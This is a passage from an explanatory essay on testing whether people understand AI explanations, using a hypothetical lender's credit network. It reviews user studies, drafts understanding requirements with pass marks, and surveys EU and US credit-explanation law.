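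| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

People did worse with an overlap of 70% than with a perfect overlay, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. This table can't be used to set a required fidelity for the lender's tree, because the percentages measure how much one coloured region overlaps another, not how often two models agree. The experiment also had no group without an overlay, so it can't show whether the less accurate overlays were better or worse than none.

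Individual scores varied widely around the 69% average. With a perfect overlay, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of 20 right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. If the lender's loan officers had the same average, some would understand the network and others wouldn't, rather than all of them understanding it moderately well. The lender would need their individual scores to tell who understood it.

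Of the 23 people who predicted well, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 said they had found none. Baer and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People may have learned to use the overlay without working out the AI's rule, or they may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Someone who sees why planets appear to move backwards by watching an orrery might also be unable to put it into words. The experiment doesn't show which reason is right, partly because the overlay was still there during the test. The lender could find out more by retesting its loan officers without the explanation.

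The job determines which of the two abilities matters more. The loan officer has to tell applicants why the network refused them, so she must be able to name the factor. A colleague who only warns people that an application is likely to fail needs to predict the network's decision.

### Spotting the model's mistakes

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at noticing when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total.

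In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York City apartments. One group had no model, while the rest had help from a linear model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied only how they presented the model. It used either two inputs or eight, and people either saw how much each input added to the price or saw the model as a black box. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

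People who saw the workings of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw the workings of the eight-input model did worse than everyone else, including people who saw a black box. So the experiment supports small models, but not the idea that showing more of a model always helps people understand it.

Being better able to simulate the model didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's prediction than by adjusting it. Yet those who saw how the small model worked followed it no more closely than those who saw the large model as a black box.

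The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who saw the model's workings corrected the error less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, produced the same result.

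Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people had too much information to take in and overlooked the odd layout. Their last two experiments support this. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, those who could see its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared.

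This evidence is limited because the apartment with three bathrooms was invented, so there was no true price to compare people's estimates with, and the participants weren't property experts. But people usually call linear models with visible weights interpretable, and Rudin would have the lender use a similar model. Whichever model it chooses, the lender could ask loan officers to form their own view of an application first, and have the software flag unusual applications.

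In the saliency map experiment, people were also much better at predicting the network's successes than its errors. They were right for 79% of the images in which it correctly found the animal, but for less than half of those in which it detected an animal that wasn't there or missed one that was. They expected the network to be correct in 67% of cases, when it was correct in 43%. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from this, because they didn't fully balance the order of the images and included none in which the network correctly found no animal.

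If loan officers make the same mistake, they will predict the network's decisions well when it behaves sensibly but badly when it doesn't, which is when applicants most need them to understand it. Testing the officers on a balanced set of approvals and refusals won't reveal this problem. The developer would have to include cases where she knows the network went wrong, such as applications with a planted typing error.

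### Feeling that one understands

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth." In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who used SHAP explanations to work out how a model behaved in general. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

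An illusion of understanding shows up as high self-ratings alongside low test scores, or as self-ratings that fall after a test. In the experiment with wavy lines, 59% of the people with a perfect overlay agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those with a 70% overlap and 37% of those with a 55% overlap, although hardly anyone in these two groups could name the right pattern and nobody in them scored above 75%. Ratings rose somewhat with scores only when the overlay was perfect, and then mainly among people who predicted well. People who did badly couldn't tell they were doing badly from their own sense of understanding.

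Hase and Bansal also found that participants' ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them predict the model's behavior on altered inputs. One of the highest-rated formats, which combined several methods, didn't clearly improve their predictions.

Ratings still have some use. If an applicant says she has no idea why the network refused her, the lender should believe her. The questionnaires by Rossberg and colleagues can also show which inputs people find confusing. But the lender shouldn't take a high rating as proof of understanding. It could ask loan officers to rate themselves before and after a test, which would at least show them how far off their ratings were.

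### Explanations without content

People can find an explanation satisfying even when it contains no information about the model. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify fake reviews with a model's help. Highlighting words in the reviews made people trust the model's predictions more, even when Lai and Tan had chosen the words at random.

Meaningless explanations don't always convince people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 2019 experiment with 60 people, in which such explanations made it harder for them to judge how well a system performed. Baer and colleagues report that incorrect explanations raised trust in some studies, while nonsensical or inaccurate ones lowered it in others. The difference may depend on whether people can see that an explanation makes no sense. This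 is easy when a map of a horse photograph highlights the sky, but an applicant can't tell whether "credit utilisation: −0.31" has anything to do with her refusal.

To detect the effect, researchers need a group that gets random explanations. If that group is as satisfied as the group with real ones, people are responding to having an explanation rather than to its content. Without such a group, the lender might find that loan officers with the tree are happier than those with nothing, and wrongly credit the tree's content.

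Random explanations can also reveal problems with an objective test. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people had to use explanations to decide which of two models was more accurate. With random explanations, they should have been right about half the time, but they weren't close to that, which the paper calls concerning. Something other than the explanations' content must have influenced their answers. Until researchers know what it was, they can't be sure how much of a good score with real explanations comes from understanding them.

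### Relying on wrong advice

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a mistake. Van der Waa and colleagues found that both rules and examples of past successes seemed to persuade people to follow the insulin advice even when it was wrong. They had expected the examples to be more convincing and the rules to have little persuasive power, because rules state only how the system decides and give no reason to think it is right. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an earlier study of doctors who treat balance disorders, in which those who received fuller explanations came to rely too much on the system.

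Showing this requires data that include both good and bad advice. Suppose the lender finds that loan officers follow the network more often once they have explanations. The explanations have helped if the officers follow it more only when it is right, but have merely made them more trusting if they follow it more in every case.

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

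weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is a person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction, and *u*₂ is the person's estimate after seeing it. Suppose the loan officer thinks an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting, the network predicts 40%, and she changes her estimate to 34%. She has moved 24 of the 30 percentage points toward the network's prediction, so her weight of advice is 24/30 = 0.8. A weight of 0 means ignoring the network, and a weight of 1 means adopting its prediction. If her weight is also 0.8 when the developer has planted an error in the application, she isn't distinguishing good predictions from bad ones.

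Following a model's advice doesn't show a lack of understanding. A loan officer who understands the network well may follow its advice because she knows it is reliable for the kind of applicant in front of her. Her behaviour on the planted errors distinguishes her from a colleague who follows the advice out of habit.

Wrong explanations may also do lasting harm. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Those who received incorrect explanations did worse both with the AI and when they later worked alone. A loan officer who spends a year reading out wrong reasons for refusals might become a worse judge of borrowers, and the lender wouldn't notice if it tested only how well she predicts the network's outputs.

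### How seldom researchers test methods on people

Most explanation methods are never tested this way. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane et al., 2021) found user studies in only 36 (31%) of 117 papers on counterfactuals. Van der Waa and colleagues cite two other surveys. In one, 97% of 62 articles stressed that explanations serve a user need, but 41% didn't evaluate their explanations with users. In the other, only 5% of 381 papers focused explicitly on evaluating explanation methods, with or without people.

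In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, a much larger count from 2025, Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers that mentioned explainability or interpretability and found that 128 (0.7%) reported a study with people. This share is much lower than the 2021 figure, but it doesn't mean that researchers now test less. Keane and colleagues looked at papers on one type of explanation, whereas a broad keyword search also picks up papers that use an existing method and mention explainability in passing. The share for papers that propose a new method probably lies between the two, but nobody seems to have counted those papers separately.

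User studies are scarce compared with the number of explanation methods, but not in absolute terms, since *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* found 100 articles to review. Baer and colleagues still described them as rare in 2026, and noted that most machine learning researchers score explanations with computational measures such as fidelity.

Cost is part of the reason, although a simple test can be cheap. Baer and colleagues paid 200 people £3 each, or £600 before fees, for a session that typically took about 12 minutes. Loan officers and regulators are harder to recruit and more expensive. With about 50 people in each group, Baer and colleagues expected to detect a difference of roughly 9 percentage points most of the time. A lender with a dozen loan officers is therefore unlikely to be able to show that a tree works better than a table, but it can still give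 each officer 40 well-chosen applications and see who can predict the network's output.

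## Writing the goal as a requirement that can be checked

If a loan officer gets 30 of 40 test questions right, the lender can't tell whether she passed unless someone set a passing score beforehand. The lender therefore needs to write down its goal before anyone takes the test. It also has to record the choices behind the test, such as who has to understand what and how inaccurate the explanation may be.

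### Three recent proposals

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of an explanation, most of which required it to make someone understand. The paper instead defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding something, in a given context and with a given goal. It requires only a contribution because people often need several exchanges before they understand. The representative has the background knowledge typical of the group. Using representatives suits the lender, which can try out a refusal letter on 50 people like its applicants but can't examine everyone it refuses.

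The definition is too loose to serve as a requirement. Leue and colleagues say that a person understands something if she has "one or several" of the abilities that Speith and colleagues listed. An applicant who merely recognised the number on her letter as a risk score would then understand the refusal. So the lender has to specify which abilities the applicant needs.

They later tighten the definition, so that the information must be provably correct and measurably contribute to understanding. They support this with an imagined traffic-control system that tells the driver of an emergency vehicle, who needs correct information, how to cross a busy junction. But under the tighter definition, the loan officer's rule about 40% of income wouldn't count as an explanation if she stated it as a fact about the network. The statement about $3,000 would count if it helped the applicant, since the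 developer can prove it by running the network. It seems better to leave truth and measurement out of the definition and put them in the requirement, where the lender can set different standards for different people.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* lists what such a requirement should specify:

- why someone wants the understanding, who needs it, and what they have to understand
- how broad and deep the understanding has to be
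- what help the person may use
- what would count as evidence that she understands
- how much time and money is available
- when the requirement has to change, and who may change it.

If there is a test, the requirement also names the task, the criteria, the assessor and the events that call for a new test. The assessor agrees to the criteria before the test.

The entry on help is easy to overlook. A loan officer who can look at the decision tree during a test shows less understanding than one who has to remember it, but that may be all her job requires. The entry on changes also matters, because the lender may have to repeat a test when staff leave, even if the network stays the same. The paper applies its ideas to two hypothetical cases, an energy-storage material and a public investment decision, but does not measure anyone's understanding. So there is no evidence yet that people understand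 more when organisations write requirements this way.

The list has no entry for falsehoods. Another part of the paper partly fills this gap. It advises anyone who explains a model with a simpler one to state which cases the simpler one covers and how much the two may disagree, including for particular groups and borderline cases. It also advises them to disclose where the simpler model is unreliable.

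*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a maintained record instead of a requirement. The idea comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory has to fit everything people have observed but needn't be true about what they can't observe. The paper's "scientific theory" of a model contains a growing record of the model's inputs and outputs, a simple surrogate model, a specification of what kind of model the surrogate may be, procedures for building and updating it, and documentation that lets outsiders check all this. The surrogate must match every recorded decision, and somebody has to update it whenever a new decision contradicts it.

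They tried this on a neural network that sorts abalone, a shellfish, into three classes from seven physical measurements. Their program summarises the network with boxes. Each box gives upper and lower limits for up to three inputs, and the class the network assigns to cases within those limits. If a new case falls outside every relevant box, the program stretches a box with the right class to include it if it can, and otherwise makes a new one. If the case falls in a box with the wrong class, the program breaks up the box and redistributes its cases. After 4,177 cases and 187 updates, 20 boxes matched the whole record.

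The lender could use such a record to decide when to revise its explanations. If updates become much more frequent after it opens a branch in a new town, the old summary evidently doesn't fit the new applicants. But a perfect match with past cases doesn't guarantee a match with the next one, just as the credit tree could match all 1,000 test applicants with the help of a list of exceptions.

A loan officer also couldn't apply boxes like these on her own, because the relevant boxes depend on which inputs LIME ranks highest for a case, and running LIME requires running the network. Müller and colleagues would give her an "interface", a program that looks up the answer to a particular question. With it she could give the applicant a reason, but she might learn very little about the network.

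### One requirement in full

The lender could combine these proposals into a requirement for its loan officers:

- Who: loan officers with no training in machine learning.
- What: why the network refuses particular applicants who aren't self-employed.
- Purpose: to give refused applicants the right reason and help them decide what to do next.
- Abilities: predicting the network's decisions, naming the inputs that made the difference, and recognising applicants whom the tree doesn't cover.
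- Help allowed: the tree and the developer's note on its limits, with two minutes for each application.
- Falsehood allowed: the tree's sharp cut-offs at three years and 40%. The officer has to tell applicants that the tree is a rough imitation. If an applicant plans to act on a figure, somebody must first run the network with her planned changes.
- Evidence: a test on 20 approvals, 20 refusals and five self-employed applicants, all new to the officer. The developer marks it.
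- Budget: one day of training for each officer and one hour a year for the test.
- Revision: whenever the developer retrains the network or rebuilds the tree, or the lender starts to serve a new group of people. The head of lending may change the requirement, but may not lower the pass mark after seeing the scores.

Even a strict factivist could accept the entry on falsehood. Running the network also protects the applicant who plans to close her oldest credit card, if she mentions her plan.

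### Four goals and their pass marks

The lender can fill in the same entries for the other three people. These are their goals in short form, with pass marks chosen for illustration:

| | What she has to understand, and why | Falsehood allowed | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Her own refusal, so that she can reapply or contest it | None about what would change her result or which data the lender used | Stand-ins read a sample letter and answer eight new yes-or-no questions, including one about closing a card | 40 of 50 people get at least seven right, including the one about the card |
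| Loan officer | Individual refusals, so that she can give the right reason | The tree's cut-offs, if she says that the tree is an imitation | 20 approvals, 20 refusals and five self-employed applicants | 17 of 20 right in each group, with the right reason for each refusal she predicts; refers all five self-employed applicants to the developer |
| Developer | How the network produces its decisions, so that she can correct faults | Any, in a first guess; none in a finding she hasn't confirmed on the network | A colleague plants five faults in copies of the network | Repairs four, and each repaired copy agrees with the original on 99% of other applications |
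| Regulator | How the network treats different groups, so that she can judge whether it is lawful | None that could hide a difference between groups | Ten sets of lending records, five of them altered to treat recent immigrants worse | Finds all five and wrongly suspects at most one of the others |

Statistics can set a minimum for these pass marks. Someone guessing the answers to eight yes-or-no questions gets seven or more right about 3.5% of the time, so a score of seven is unlikely to be luck. With a pass mark of five, about 36% of guessers would pass.

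A loan officer who relies on the tree can match the network only as often as the tree does. Suppose the network refused 150 of the 900 test applicants who aren't self-employed, and the 30 applicants in that group on whom the tree disagrees with the network are all among those refusals. The tree matches only 120 of the 150, or 80%. An officer who followed it perfectly would get an average of 16 of 20 refusals right, and she would miss the pass mark of 17 about 59% of the time. More training wouldn't help her, so the lender would have to improve the tree or lower the pass mark.

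Setting a threshold between the minimum and the maximum requires a judgement about which mistakes people should have to live with. If 40 of 50 stand-ins pass, perhaps one refused applicant in five will misunderstand her letter. The network refuses 200 of every 1,000 applicants, so about 40 of those 200 would misunderstand theirs. The lender might find this acceptable if those applicants can phone a loan officer. The applicants might disagree, especially if they don't realise they need to phone.

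The regulator's pass mark is stricter about missed discrimination than about false suspicion, since she can investigate a suspicion and drop it. A lender worried about its reputation might want to be stricter about false suspicion. There is no score at which a person starts to understand, so the two can't settle their disagreement by collecting more data, but they can state whose losses they counted. The lender pays for the training while applicants suffer from the mistakes, which is a good reason not to let the lender choose the pass marks alone.

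The lender can't make a regulator take a test, either. In practice, the lender can use the regulator's goal to work out which records she will need, and her office would have to check whether its staff can use them.

### Where the goals conflict

A loan officer with two minutes needs a small tree, but a regulator who wants to know about the self-employed needs an accurate one. Müller and colleagues prioritize accuracy. If their program can't use three inputs to tell apart two cases with different outputs, it allows a fourth input and rebuilds every box. The surrogate then matches the record again, but its rules are longer and harder to read.

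However, the lender can give people different explanations drawn from one detailed record, such as a simple page for loan officers and a longer report for the regulator. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* recommends something similar, with each version stating what it simplifies and linking to the evidence. The paper warns that a shared account can turn into the authorised interpretation, so people may need independent accounts for adversarial scrutiny. The regulator may need one, because a report drawn from the lender's record can't show how the network treats immigrants if the lender never recorded applicants' country of birth.

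Disclosure can also conflict with the lender's interests. The lender may regard the network as a trade secret, and it has some reason to worry that applicants will game it. Suppose applicants learn that the network measures the length of credit history from the oldest account on file. A young applicant might have her mother add her to a twenty-year-old credit card. Her file would then show a long history, although she is no more likely to repay than before. If many people did this, the length of credit history would stop predicting defaults and the lender would lose money.

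But the applicant who closed her oldest card needed to know the same fact to avoid a second refusal. The lender can't tell people who need it without also telling people who would misuse it. The lender could instead make gaming less rewarding, for instance by ignoring accounts that belong to someone else. This would be fairer to applicants than keeping the definition secret, and would probably make the network's predictions more reliable.

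One letter may also lack room to address both of the applicant's goals, reapplying and contesting the refusal. If it gives only the $3,000 figure, it may distract her from contesting the refusal.

### What European law requires

The law sets some of this for the lender. If the lender operates in the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, such as a refusal of credit.

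The EU's Court of Justice interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that implied her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

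The CJEU held that the agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, even if the calculation is complex. It also held that merely sending her a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna had thought the agency should instead give the customer the formula, the value it had assigned to each of her details, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

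A full description of a network, which Erasmus and colleagues would accept as an explanation, would therefore fail this legal standard. A counterfactual might meet it, because the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

The CJEU ruled that a company can't refuse to answer simply by citing trade secrets. It must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austria may not exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule. The applicant therefore doesn't need to be able to verify the lender's whole account herself, but she depends on an official who can.

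The judgment ties the explanation to contesting a decision. The GDPR gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the result, and the judges reasoned that people can't fully use these rights unless they understand the reasons for the decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, states that the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision. The law requires information for this purpose, but a court would judge the lender's letter, and the lender wouldn't have to show that any applicant had understood it.

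This makes the suggestion about different data less adequate than it first appears, unless the lender also covers data that could give the applicant grounds to complain, such as her country of birth.

A lender can't necessarily avoid these duties by having a person sign off on the refusal. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises an earlier ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

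The EU's AI Act adds two duties. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. This comes close to requiring an ability, but of the lender and its staff rather than the applicant. Article 86 lets the applicant ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if it was based on the system's output and significantly affects her in a way she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

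In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed high-risk obligations under the EU AI Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For credit assessment, among other uses, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Under the amended Act's *Article 113*, the delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 13.

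Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use Article 86 against the lender before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Courts may have to decide who is right.

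Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It therefore matters most when a loan officer really makes the decision herself and uses the network's output as one piece of evidence, since the GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover that case. Like the GDPR, Article 86 requires intelligible information. It doesn't by itself let the applicant overturn the refusal, though the explanation could help her use another legal remedy.

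The Omnibus also softened a duty that affects the loan officer. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but they now only have to take measures to support its development. The lender could probably meet the new duty with a training course, even if its officers would fail a test afterwards.

### What US law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses someone credit to send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

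This is mainly a demand for information. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The lender would not have to tell the applicant whether she had lived at her address for too short a time, or how long would have been enough.

If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to tell her which agency supplied it, and that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. Neither law gives her a general right to have a person reconsider the decision, as the GDPR does for automated decisions, but she can sue if she believes the lender discriminated against her.

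Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, points out that whether a recipient understands is an empirical question, which making information visible doesn't settle. None of these laws requires the lender to check whether its applicants understand. An American lender could comply by giving "amount of debt" and "length of credit history" as its reasons, and the applicant could read both, then pay off her oldest card and close it, without realizing that closing it could shorten her credit history.
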